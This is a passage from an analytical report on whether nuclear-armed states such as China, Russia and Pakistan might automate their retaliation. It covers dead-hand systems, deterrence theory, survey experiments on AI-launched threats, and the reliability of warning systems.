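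Future evidence could help tell these possibilities apart. Tests of command rockets, or a network of blast sensors linked to launch units, would suggest a dead hand. A second command post with its own nuclear staff, or a drill in which crews fire after losing contact with Pyongyang, would suggest delegation.

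## Do China, Russia and Pakistan fit the pattern?

Johnson listed China and Pakistan alongside North Korea as states that might automate their nuclear forces to keep control with a few trusted people. Horowitz adds Russia, whose interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons he calls "a large caveat" to his expectation that most countries will avoid them. In all three countries a leader or an army faces few checks, but their arsenals differ greatly in size, which helps separate the effects of vulnerability from those of centralised command. The hypothesis concerns how secure each state's second strike is, who can order nuclear use, what the state has automated and what launch posture it keeps.

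### China's growing arsenal

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and has promised ever since not to use one first. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, traces this restraint to Mao Zedong, who wanted the bomb mainly to stop other countries from threatening China with theirs. Mao thought a small force would be enough, and his successors kept a "lean and effective" arsenal for decades. They also stored the warheads apart from the missiles. In his essay for the Modern War Institute, Johnson found no evidence that Beijing had authorised officers to launch if a first strike killed the leadership. An attacker who destroyed the leaders or the depots might therefore have escaped retaliation.

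China's nuclear force is no longer small. The Pentagon estimated in 2020 that China had a little over 200 warheads. Its *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) puts the total at a little over 600 at the end of 2024, on course for more than 1,000 by 2030. In 2021 outside researchers discovered three fields containing hundreds of new missile silos. China is still far behind the United States, with about 3,700 warheads, and Russia, with about 4,300, according to the Federation of American Scientists, quoted in Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025).

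### Towards launch on warning

The Pentagon believes that China is working towards an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which closely resembles launch on warning. Infrared satellites would detect an attack first, and China probably added two in 2024 and early 2025. They can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then confirm the alert and track the missiles.

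If the missiles take half an hour to arrive, Chinese leaders would have at most about 26 minutes to confirm the attack, decide, send the order and get their own missiles out of the silos. A missile fired from a submarine near China would leave them much less time.

In December 2024 the Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based missiles, fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as such a counterstrike would require. The Pentagon also thinks China has put missiles in more than 100 of the new silos.

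Some of this evidence is firmer than the rest. Anyone with good satellite images can count the silos, and other governments can track satellites and test launches. But the United States infers that the silos contain missiles, and it is a further inference that these missiles are meant to be launched on warning. The silos would help to protect the force even if China did not plan to launch on warning, because an attacker would have to hit every silo that might be loaded. A missile in a silo might also have no warhead, although it would need one to be launched within minutes.

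Cheng agrees that China is probably adopting the posture, but considers it unclear how much authority Beijing will delegate and how much confirmation it will require before firing. Su and colleagues report that Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of the Rocket Force, claimed in 2020 that China could already respond "within a few minutes" and retaliate before enemy weapons landed. Five years later the Pentagon still described only progress towards this ability, so Yang may have been stating an ambition or trying to deter an attack.

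China says it still holds to its no-first-use pledge. Cheng finds its doctrine and operations consistent with the pledge, though she thinks leaders might abandon it under an existential threat. Launching on warning of a real attack would arguably keep the pledge, because the enemy would have fired first. But if the warning were false, China would be the first to use nuclear weapons.

### A purged missile force

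An order to use nuclear weapons would come from the top of China's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Xi has concentrated power in his own hands and has removed many of the officers who would pass on such an order. The Pentagon lists two Rocket Force commanders, several of their deputies and a leading engineer among those he dismissed. In 2023 he gave senior posts in the force to officers from the navy and air force, probably because he wanted loyal outsiders. In November 2024 the authorities suspended Admiral Miao Hua, who had been responsible for keeping the armed forces loyal.

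Xi purged China's missile force and, as far as outsiders can see, replaced the officers with other officers. If distrust of officers leads rulers to prefer machines, he should be a strong candidate to automate. He is also raising the force's readiness, and crews with missiles that can launch within minutes have more physical power to misuse them. China may rely on coded locks to prevent such misuse.

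The official accusations in the purge mostly concern corruption, and the Pentagon thinks the scandal may have made leaders doubt the force's readiness. Xi may therefore worry more that the missiles will not work than that his officers will disobey him, and automating the launch order would not make the missiles more reliable.

### The fear of missing an attack

The best evidence for the hypothesis in China comes from 2018 work by Lora Saalman, who co-wrote the report by Su and colleagues. She found, as Horowitz and colleagues summarise it, that Chinese officials gave priority to avoiding false negatives, whereas American officials worried first about false positives. The Chinese officials feared a sudden attack with fast, hard-to-detect weapons. They doubted that their warning systems would register it in time, and they saw American weapons of this kind improving.

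A state unsure of its second-strike capability would be expected to have this fear. Saalman's finding is also useful because it concerns what officials say they fear, so it does not require guessing their motives from the weapons they build.

However, it predates the satellites China added in 2024 and 2025. Better warning may have eased the fear but has probably not removed it, because infrared satellites detect the heat of large rocket motors, and a stealthy cruise missile gives off much less. Su and colleagues report that China is also developing radars to detect stealth aircraft and low-flying cruise missiles, which suggests that its planners still worry about attacks the satellites would miss.

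AI could help combine the data from all these sensors quickly. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that China was investing heavily in AI decision support, partly so that its forces could recognise and answer a disarming attack sooner. They thought Chinese officials might be prone to automation bias, because Chinese military theorists write about winning wars through scientific planning and superior information. But those theorists are writing about war in general, and many armies hope AI will speed up their decisions.

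No public evidence shows that China uses AI to judge a nuclear warning. Some Chinese specialists have warned against relying on it. Lu Chuanying, a former head of a cyberspace research centre in Shanghai, argues that opaque AI in systems such as nuclear control would complicate decisions and make people doubt the system in an emergency.

China's use of AI in surveillance is easier to see. Its Taijing-4 03 radar satellite, which analysts believe carries AI processors for identifying targets, has taken images of an American naval base in Norfolk, Virginia. The satellite could help China find another country's forces, but it has no known role in deciding whether China is under attack.

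### Why was China least ready when it was weakest?

China's history is a serious difficulty for the hypothesis. In the earlier numerical example, the vulnerable state was willing to launch on much weaker evidence than the secure one. But China kept its warheads in storage when it had few weapons and poor warning, and began moving towards launch on warning as its arsenal tripled.

China had no warning satellites or long-range radars, so it could not launch on warning. A defender of the hypothesis could cite this to explain why China does not fit the pattern. But China could still have pre-delegated launch authority or built a crude dead hand, and there is no evidence that it did either. Lack of technology therefore does not explain why China left itself so exposed to decapitation.

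Another answer is that the threat has grown faster than the arsenal. Several scholars whom Cheng cites think China is responding to American missile defences and to what it sees as a greater American willingness to use nuclear weapons. David Logan and Phillip Saunders, for example, believe it wants a second-strike force that can survive these developments. Chinese leaders might feel less secure with 600 warheads than they did with 200 if they think the United States has become much better at finding mobile missiles and intercepting any that survive an attack.

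This would rescue the hypothesis but make it harder to test. If analysts infer how insecure a government feels from how ready its weapons are, then readiness can never count against the hypothesis. They need separate evidence of that fear. Saalman's research provides some for the late 2010s, but there is no comparable evidence from the 1960s and 1970s to show that the fear has increased.

The expansion may also have motives other than fear. Logan and Saunders think China might eventually seek as many weapons as the United States if it comes to see them as a mark of great-power status. Gerald Brown, another analyst Cheng cites, thinks Beijing wants to deter foreign intervention in a war over Taiwan. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment sees both insecurity and ambition behind the expansion. He adds that it was easier to expand rapidly because Xi has surrounded himself with a small, loyal circle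 in which few people debate nuclear policy. Zhao's account is that centralised rule affects nuclear policy by silencing objections, whereas Johnson and Horowitz expect it to make the ruler fear his officers.

Doctrine best explains China's early restraint. Mao thought nuclear weapons had great psychological power but little use in fighting a war. A leader who believes that even a small chance of retaliation will deter an enemy doesn't need to launch quickly, and can safely store warheads apart from their missiles. If this explanation is right, beliefs about deterrence shaped China's posture more than vulnerability did. The hypothesis would then need an added condition, that vulnerable states automate only if their leaders also think deterrence requires near-certain retaliation.

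Those beliefs may now be changing. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute compared the 2017 and 2020 editions of *Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, and found that the later one dropped references to limits on the country's nuclear forces. But Cheng cautions that such texts do not necessarily reflect the views of Chinese leaders.

### Russia's large arsenal

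Russia has the world's largest nuclear stockpile and can fire from silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of these at once. By the usual measures, Russia's second-strike capability is about as secure as the American one.

Russia's leaders nonetheless describe a threat to their nuclear forces, and Horowitz and colleagues report that they fear American long-range conventional strikes combined with missile defences. In 2024 and 2025 Ukrainian drones, some of them guided by AI, damaged Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers. These attacks did not come close to disarming Russia, but they showed that a country without nuclear weapons could damage parts of Russia's nuclear forces. A government that relies on early warning would take the loss of radars seriously.

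In Russia, the president decides on nuclear use, probably through procedures much like the Soviet ones. Russia's published doctrine, revised in November 2024, lists data on a ballistic missile launch among the conditions that could lead to nuclear use. This allows launch on warning but does not show that Russia would choose it, especially since Podvig presents evidence that Soviet leaders planned to wait for explosions before retaliating.

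Russia still has Perimeter and has also invested in more ordinary automation. In 2014 it opened a National Defence Control Centre in Moscow, which combines information for conventional and nuclear operations. Horowitz and colleagues say the government is funding AI partly to analyse such data. General Karakayev, the commander of the missile forces, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which does not rule it out later. He said his forces were introducing AI to automate some routine operations, but that the technology was not yet fully studied.

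### Poseidon and uncrewed delivery

Russia differs most clearly from the other nuclear powers in its interest in delivering nuclear weapons without a crew. Poseidon, formerly called Status-6, is a nuclear-armed torpedo powered by a small reactor that gives it intercontinental range. President Putin announced it in March 2018 as a response to American missile defences.

Little is known about Poseidon's software. One Russian source suggested that it might use AI to evade the ships and aircraft hunting it. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton instead expects Poseidon to follow a simple, fairly direct route, because simple guidance is more reliable. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that it can choose its own target.

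In October 2025 Putin announced that Russia had tested Poseidon the day before, launching it from a submarine and running it on its reactor. A few days later Russia launched the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine reportedly designed to carry it. A successful test would be an advance but would not make Poseidon operational. Su and colleagues wrote that month that no autonomous nuclear weapon was thought to be in service. In spring 2026 Horowitz wrote that there was still controversy over whether Poseidon existed and how close it was to deployment.

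How much human control the torpedo would remove would depend on how Russia used it. If a crew fired it at a target leaders had already chosen, it would resemble a very slow ballistic missile. Because it is so slow, the war could end while it was still on its way, and its commanders might be unable to recall it.

Horowitz notes that, in theory, Russia could instead leave Poseidon near the American coast for years. Russia has also reportedly developed a launcher that sits on the seabed. A weapon waiting there would need either a signal to attack or a rule for deciding on its own when to attack. A planner who feared losing contact with the weapon might prefer the rule. Unlike firing a torpedo on a direct order, this would automate the release of a nuclear weapon. No public evidence shows that Russia plans to do this.

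Russia has also shown some interest in uncrewed bombers. In 2012 an air force general said Russia could have an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. This remark about a distant possibility is much weaker evidence than a torpedo in testing.

The United States has had similar technology but has been more cautious. General Rand wanted a crew aboard the B-21 bomber, although it would reportedly be able to fly without one. In a 2013 plan for the future of drones, the Air Force had already doubted that they could safely carry out nuclear strikes without new safeguards, and said it might not consider using them for such strikes even then. Horowitz thinks confidence in the American second strike may be one reason for this reluctance.

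The contrast fits the hypothesis only if Russian leaders feel much less secure than the size of their arsenal suggests. Horowitz explains the contrast somewhat differently, saying that Russia sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's and so might have to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This is plausible, but a government can fear losing a conventional war and still be quite sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. If fear of losing a conventional war also counts as insecurity, the hypothesis covers many more states and predicts less about each of them.

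Poseidon would also not protect Russia's leaders, since someone must still order its launch. It mainly addresses the worry that American defences will intercept Russian missiles.

### Pakistan's short warning and powerful army

Pakistan is the clearest case of a state with little time to respond. It has roughly 170 warheads, about as many as India. Its planners fear that India could destroy many of these before Pakistan used them, or that India's larger army could overrun them. India's strike on the Nur Khan air base in May 2025 made it obvious how little warning Pakistan would have and how exposed its command centres are.

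Pakistan's National Command Authority, a group of ministers and senior officers chaired by the prime minister, formally decides on nuclear use. In practice the army dominates nuclear policy, and its position became stronger in November 2025, when parliament passed the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the constitution. The amendment made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, head of all the armed forces as well. It abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, which an officer from any service could hold. It also created a commander of the National Strategic Command to run the nuclear forces. The prime minister appoints this commander, but only from the army and on the army chief's recommendation.

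These changes concentrate authority without automating anything. They also mean that Pakistan does not fit the argument about distrust well, since its prime minister lacks the power to impose automation on the army. The army chief has less reason to fear the army as an institution. He might distrust rivals within it, but he could now choose a commander he trusted.

Pakistan's main debate about launch authority is whether to delegate it to commanders, not whether to automate it. In 2011 Pakistan first tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres that is meant to stop an Indian armoured advance. To be useful, its launchers would have to be fairly close to the fighting, where India could destroy them or cut their communications. Critics therefore suspect that Pakistan would have to pre-delegate authority to field commanders, at least once a war had begun.

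Pakistani officials say that the National Command Authority controls every nuclear weapon, including the short-range ones. This may well be true in peacetime, when reports suggest that Pakistan stores its warheads separately. In a fast war, it would probably be harder to keep that control without making the short-range Nasr missile much less useful. The government would have to delegate launch authority early, accept that some launchers might never receive an order, or have very reliable communications. Outsiders do not know which of these it has planned for.

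There is no public evidence that Pakistan has automated its nuclear warning or launch decisions. Su and colleagues note that India and Pakistan have largely explored military AI without explicit links to nuclear weapons. They and Horowitz suggest only that Pakistan may have an incentive to automate. Pakistan has also looked for ways to avoid having to make a nuclear decision. In August 2025 it announced a new army rocket force, which would let it answer Indian strikes with conventional missiles.

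### India as a contrast

The argument about distrustful autocrats should not apply to India, where civilians firmly control the nuclear forces. Only the political council of its Nuclear Command Authority can authorise nuclear use, while a separate executive council advises it.

Yet India may be raising its readiness too. It has begun to put its Agni missiles in sealed canisters, which let crews keep them on mobile launchers with warheads already attached. It has also reportedly negotiated with Russia to buy an early-warning radar with a range of 6,000 kilometres. Some analysts think India is building the means to launch on warning, though canisters also protect missiles and make them easier to move. If they are right, India, a democracy facing two nuclear rivals, is moving in much the same direction as China.

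### What the comparison supports

| State | Second strike | Who can order nuclear use | Known or reported automation | Launch posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Growing, but officials have feared a surprise attack | The top leadership, under Xi | Early-warning satellites and radars | No first use; probably moving towards launch on warning |
| Russia | Large and varied, but leaders fear missile defence and conventional strikes | The president, probably with senior military figures involved | Perimeter; Poseidon in testing | Launch on warning permitted; actual plans uncertain |
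| Pakistan | Small, with very little warning time | The National Command Authority, dominated by the army | None known in launch decisions | First use possible; warheads reportedly stored apart in peacetime |
| India | Small, with more territory in which to hide weapons | A civilian political council | None known in launch decisions | No first use; readiness possibly rising |

Saalman's finding supports the claim that insecure states worry more about missing an attack, and therefore have more reason to want fast, sensitive warning systems. Russia's pursuit of Poseidon supports the broader claim that such states may adopt risky automation, provided that its leaders doubt their second-strike capability. Poseidon is the only one of these cases that goes beyond warning and communications to the testing of a new uncrewed nuclear weapon.

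China's long restraint and Pakistan's choices both count against a simple link between vulnerability and automation. Pakistan has the smallest margin for error of the three, yet it has apparently relied on officers, mobile missiles and a wider choice of weapons. The argument that leaders automate because they distrust their officers fits the two countries even less well. Xi has purged his missile force and replaced its commanders with people he trusts more, and in Pakistan the officers themselves hold most of the power.

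China's move towards launch on warning is ambiguous evidence for the hypothesis. The United States has kept the option of launching on warning for decades despite its secure submarines, partly because missiles in silos are easy to target. China may be adopting the posture because it feels insecure, or because it now has silos to protect and the satellites to make a quick launch possible. The lack of public evidence for AI in Chinese or Pakistani launch decisions is also ambiguous, since both governments would have good reason to keep such a system secret.

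## Would automatic retaliation make deterrence stronger or safer?

A government that builds a dead hand may hope to make deterrence stronger, by making enemies more afraid to attack, and safer, by making its own leaders less tempted to launch on an uncertain warning. A system could do one without the other, because even if enemies believe it is certain to retaliate, it could also retaliate for an attack that never happened.

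### Making a suicidal threat believable

Nuclear retaliation cannot save the people an attack has already killed, and it may provoke further strikes on the survivors. An attacker might therefore gamble that the other side's surviving leaders would not retaliate. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) observed that threats are hard to believe when carrying them out would be irrational or would harm the person making them. He listed four remedies: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up something to forfeit, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing to be irrational. Automatic retaliation is an extreme form of binding oneself.

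Strategists often explain the idea with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve or crash. This works only if the other driver sees it and has not thrown out his own wheel.

In 1960 Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, took this reasoning to its limit with an imaginary "Doomsday Machine". In the passage reprinted as *Herman Kahn’s Doomsday Machine* (2014), he supposed that for $10 billion the United States could build a device able to kill everyone on Earth, bury it, and connect it to a computer and hundreds of sensors. The computer would set off the device if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Apart from problems such as coding errors, the machine seemed to be the ideal deterrent against a direct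 attack, since a Soviet leader who ordered one would also be killing the Soviet population.

Kahn described the Doomsday Machine in order to reject it. According to the Hudson Institute, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to cause accidents, and controllable. The machine is frightening and inexorable, but if deterrence failed for any reason, it would kill everyone before anybody could intervene. Kahn thought most leaders would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack than buy one. A real dead hand is closer to what he called a "Homicide Pact Machine", with which the two sides would automatically destroy each other. He thought it had many of the same drawbacks in less extreme form.

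In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued that a threat can work even if it is not certain to be carried out. He gave the example of someone in a rowing boat who threatens to tip it over and drown them both unless his companion rows. Nobody would believe him, but if he rocks the boat so that it might tip over, his companion has a reason to row. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

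Schelling imagined a black box containing a roulette wheel, with a known chance each day of starting a total nuclear war. Nobody could stop it until the enemy gave in. If the risk were 1% a week, the chance of war would be about 10% after ten weeks and 41% after a year. He noted that a more automatic mechanism might be less risky, because an enemy who knows that nobody can stop it has less reason to hold out and test the other side's nerve.

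A faulty dead hand would work partly like Schelling's box. Each day it was on during a crisis would carry some chance of a mistaken launch, and an enemy who knew this would have a reason to end the crisis quickly. The fault could therefore make the system more useful for coercion as well as more dangerous.

Doubts about whether leaders would carry out a threat matter less when the threat is to retaliate for a nuclear attack. An attacker could hardly count on the survivors to weigh costs and benefits calmly. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) cites research suggesting that the desire for revenge makes leaders ready to retaliate even when they would gain nothing.

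A vulnerable state's bigger problem is whether it could retaliate. Suppose an attacker thinks that the state has a 21% chance of being able to retaliate and that its leaders, if able, are 80% likely to do so. The overall chance of retaliation is then about 17%. Removing all doubt about the leaders' willingness would raise it only to 21%. Raising the chance of being able to retaliate from 21% to 63%, while leaving the decision to people, would raise the overall chance to about 50%. Most of the deterrent benefit in this example comes from a command system that survives the attack, and Perimeter could provide that with officers making the final decision.

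### Automated threats in an experiment

Removing human choice should matter more for threats that leaders would be unlikely to carry out, such as using nuclear weapons to protect a conquest. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this in three survey experiments in Britain, with hypotheses registered in advance.

In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch, while in the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed Putin's order, and in the second they have also confirmed that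 the system is on.

The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from answers about the human-controlled one.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO intervenes | 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% for both) |
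| Support for intervening | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20% of people strongly opposed intervening when the threat was automated, compared with 11% when Putin kept control. But between 42% and 47% still supported intervening, depending on the version. The second experiment used milder wording, leaving out a sentence that said a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin, and the effect on support for intervening was no longer statistically significant.

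The Members of Parliament (MPs) were more willing to back down from an automated threat, even though they did not think it was more likely to lead to nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates because the technology was new and nobody can bargain with a computer. Alternatively, the MPs may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if the threat was automated. The experiment did not test either explanation. The difference could also be due to chance. If automation had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear about one time in fifty, and this was one of three outcomes measured.

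These answers show how people react to a written scenario in which they face no danger. A prime minister in a real crisis would have intelligence briefings, allies to consult and days of argument with colleagues. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which elites generally responded as the public did, which makes the results more relevant to leaders. But those experiments were also surveys, so the review cannot show how leaders behave when the threat is real.

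The scenario also concerns an invader using nuclear threats to keep what it has taken, whereas a dead hand is meant to deter a first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz leave automation's effect on that kind of deterrence to future research. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an article about the results, they call the effects they found "meaningful but modest".

Automated threats did not provoke the expected backlash. The public was no keener on military spending, and no more opposed to nuclear disarmament, than when Putin kept control. *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the study, did find both reactions when it compared automated threats with vague ones that did not mention nuclear weapons. This suggests that the explicit nuclear threat caused most of the backlash and automating it added little. A government that has already decided to make such a threat may therefore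 see little political downside in automating it.

### Can a dead hand buy time?

Some of the insiders who described Perimeter said its purpose was to help Soviet leaders wait instead of launching on a doubtful warning. It could do this by raising s, the chance of retaliating after riding out an attack. In the earlier formula, the launch threshold is F / (F + L(1 − s)), where F is the harm from launching on a false alarm and L is the harm from losing the ability to retaliate, so the threshold rises with s.

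The vulnerable state in the earlier example had an s of 0.21. Suppose it builds a dead hand that works 95% of the time, so that retaliation no longer depends on its leaders surviving, and command rockets that give the order a 95% chance of getting through. If the chance that enough weapons remain is still 70%, s rises to 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.63. The launch threshold then rises from 56% to 73% if F equals L, and from 86% to 93% if F is five times L.

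If F equals L, leaders who thought an alarm was 65% likely to be true would launch without the dead hand but wait with it, avoiding a 35% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. But the dead hand would change their decision only for alarms they judged between 56% and 73% likely to be true. With or without it, they would wait on less convincing alarms and launch on more convincing ones.

The formula leaves out the chance that the dead hand retaliates when there has been no attack. Suppose leaders switch it on during 100 alarms. Ninety-nine are false, and the leaders would have dismissed them even without it. They judge the other alarm 65% likely to be true, and wait instead of launching because they have the dead hand. On average, waiting prevents 0.35 mistaken wars. If the system has more than about a 1-in-280 chance of firing by mistake during each false alarm, it will cause more mistaken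 wars than it prevents.

It would be hard to show that a system was that reliable. Engineers would need about 840 realistic tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 280, and they cannot stage a realistic nuclear attack even once. Leaders could reduce the risk by switching the system on only for serious alarms, but this would make them more likely to die before switching it on. Requiring officers to approve the launch could also catch some mistakes, but it would lower s somewhat.

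The calculation counts only mistaken wars, but a dead hand that enemies knew about might prevent some deliberate attacks. A government that thought such an attack likely could reasonably accept more risk of a false trigger. However, better communications and protected deputies would also raise s without adding a machine that could fire by itself.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

The best-known recent case for automatic retaliation concerns the United States, which has some of the most secure second-strike forces. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argue that new weapons are leaving presidents too little time to respond. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, while land-based missiles take about 30 minutes and submarine-launched ones about 15. Lowther and McGiffin quote an estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike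 six minutes after launch, and they worry about cruise missiles that radar might miss.

Lowther and McGiffin consider four ways the United States could respond to the shortage of time. It could make its forces better able to survive a surprise attack, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways, but it would have to accept that many Americans would die before it responded. It could plan to strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. It could place its own fast or stealthy weapons close to its rivals, hoping that shared danger would push them into arms control. Or it could build an AI system that detects an attack, chooses among responses the president has already approved and directs the forces to carry one out. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that AI often fails, and they say they care more about getting the country to address the problem than about which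 option it chooses.

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes a nuclear response system with manual and automatic modes. Soon after an election, the new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would identify an attack and show the president the response that best matched those earlier choices. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and warn the enemy that any strike would bring an automatic response.

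Presidents do not normally take part in nuclear exercises, so a president might have to decide on retaliation for the first time with less than ten minutes to think. The manual mode would help by letting the president plan beforehand, though a president could do that without new software.

In its automatic mode, Lowther and McGiffin's American system would respond when it detected incoming weapons, without waiting for explosions. That is automated launch on warning, and a false warning could start a war before anyone had seen whether the missiles were real. Lowther and McGiffin say the system would serve a similar purpose to Perimeter, which they say let Soviet leaders ride out a first strike, but the automatic mode would not buy time as Perimeter might have.

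To prevent this, they would have several algorithms of different designs assess the same data, and pass the result on only if all agreed. Three independent algorithms that were each wrong 1% of the time would all be wrong only once in a million cases. But their errors might not be independent. If one cause, such as a faulty sensor, made all three wrong once in a thousand cases, the combined error rate would be about a thousand times higher. Any disagreement would go to a human, who might be dead or out of contact during a real attack. An enemy who could make just one algorithm err might therefore stop the system from retaliating.

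O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that the threat was less new than Lowther and McGiffin claimed. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is hard to track, but over long distances it is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so leaders would have more time to respond to it. The Poseidon torpedo could not reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. Submarines with cruise missiles have been able to threaten Washington for decades, and American missile submarines at sea would survive an attack on the capital.

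O'Brien preferred cheaper and more familiar precautions, such as mobile command posts, letters of last resort for submarine captains, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. For a country with submarines already at sea, these would provide most of the benefit of a dead hand. In the earlier example, a machine that could replace dead leaders raised the secure state's chance of retaliating only from 90% to 93%, and raised its launch threshold by less than three percentage points. Lowther and McGiffin's argument would apply better to a country with a small arsenal and an easily destroyed capital.

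### Proving that the machine exists

It is harder for a government to show that it has given up control of its missiles than for a driver to show that he has thrown away the steering wheel. Schwartz and Horowitz think a government would be very unlikely to share the system's source code, because an enemy could search it for weaknesses. Even if it did, outsiders could not be sure that the missiles were running that version or that the leader had no hidden way to cancel a launch.

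Leaders also have a reason to bluff. If rivals would back down from an automated threat, a government could deter them by claiming to have an automatic system, without building one and risking an accident. Rivals know this and may discount the claim. North Korea's law on automatic retaliation has this problem, because outsiders cannot tell whether any equipment exists to carry it out.

Schwartz and Horowitz say that demonstrations, intelligence from spies or intercepted messages, and public statements that would embarrass a leader caught lying could still make the claim more believable. They add that rivals may be more likely to believe a government that is losing a war, or an autocracy known to distrust its armed forces. If so, the insecure autocracies that might most want a dead hand would also find it easiest to convince others that they had one.

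A threat can work even if a rival doubts it. If the rival would lose 1 unit by giving in and 100 in a nuclear war, it should give in once it thinks that resisting carries more than a 1% risk of war. This helps a government whose automated system is in doubt, but it also helps one making an ordinary threat. The MPs thought the human-controlled threat had a 39% chance of leading to nuclear use, so Putin hardly needed automation to make them fear war.

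Schwartz and Horowitz suggest a treaty banning automated launch, but concede that checking compliance might be impossible. A government would find it as hard to prove that it had kept humans in control as to prove that it had removed them.

### Secrecy and deception

A dead hand kept secret, as Perimeter was, may reassure its owners but cannot deter anyone else. Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* contains a fictional example, which Daniel Ellsberg, who worked with Kahn at RAND, describes in an account published by WTTW. The Soviet leader installs a doomsday machine before telling the world about it, and a rogue American commander's bomber sets it off.

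Publicising an automatic retaliation system also creates risks. An enemy will look for its sensors, transmitters and software, and may attack them first. The more the enemy knows about what triggers retaliation, the more easily it can attack without triggering it. But if the government keeps the trigger vague, the enemy may set off the system by accident because it doesn't know which actions to avoid.

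Deception could also cause a launch. Johnson lists false-flag operations, in which an attacker pretends to be someone else, among the ways an adversary could exploit an automated system. A third country or a terrorist group might try to start a war between two other countries by feeding false data to the sensors or by detonating a nuclear weapon. Even if the system correctly confirmed the explosion, it could retaliate against the wrong country.

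O'Brien stresses that the data would be least reliable when the machine most needed them. Before a war, an enemy has a strong incentive to flood sensors with misleading information. Once fighting starts, it may destroy satellites and communication links that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that taught itself to play Go, but O'Brien points out that in Go both players can always see where the stones are. People would also struggle with missing and contradictory reports, although they could wait for better ones. Engineers could program a machine to wait too, but the longer it waited, the greater the chance that an attack would destroy it before it acted.

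### Stopping a war that has started

Deterrence can fail without a full-scale attack. A rogue crew might launch a single missile, or an enemy might strike one base and then offer to talk. Surviving leaders could hold back, respond on a small scale or demand an explanation, but an automatic system would apply the response chosen before the attack. Horowitz and colleagues warn that automation could narrow leaders' options in this way and make escalation harder to control.

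A more flexible machine would make a weaker commitment, because if leaders can switch it off, an enemy may hold out in the hope that they will. If they cannot, it may go on launching after the enemy has surrendered or after everyone has realised that the alarm was false. Schelling's black box was supposed to stop once the enemy complied, so someone or something would have to determine whether the enemy had done so. A dead hand that takes over only when the leaders are gone avoids part of this problem, because living leaders can still negotiate. But once they were dead, the enemy might have nobody to arrange a ceasefire with.

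A rival might also respond by automating its own forces. Kahn imagined an American computer that would destroy the world if the Soviet Union broke any of a published list of rules. He expected the Soviets to rush to build their own, and the first rule on each side's list would probably forbid the other from building such a computer.

Two automated retaliation systems would be more dangerous than one. If each had an independent 1% chance of firing by mistake during a crisis, the chance that at least one did would be almost 2%. If only one side had automated, leaders on the other side might recognise a mistaken launch and limit their response, but a second automated system could retaliate before anyone had time to explain the mistake.

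## How can automation mislead the people who still decide?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). But the people who decide will learn of an attack from sensors and software, and perhaps from an AI adviser. A false alarm caused by a technical fault does harm only if someone mistakenly believes it, and people are more likely to believe equipment that has nearly always been right.

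### How often is an alarm true?

Because nuclear attacks are so rare, even good sensors can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that officers check their sensors on 100,000 occasions, and that an attack is under way on 1 in 1,000 of them, or 100. (No state expects so many attacks, but only the proportions affect the result.) If the sensors detect 99% of attacks, they raise 99 true alarms. If they also give a false alarm on 1% of the other 99,900 occasions, they raise 999 false ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are true. An officer who has heard that the system is "99% accurate" might assume that an alarm is almost certainly true.

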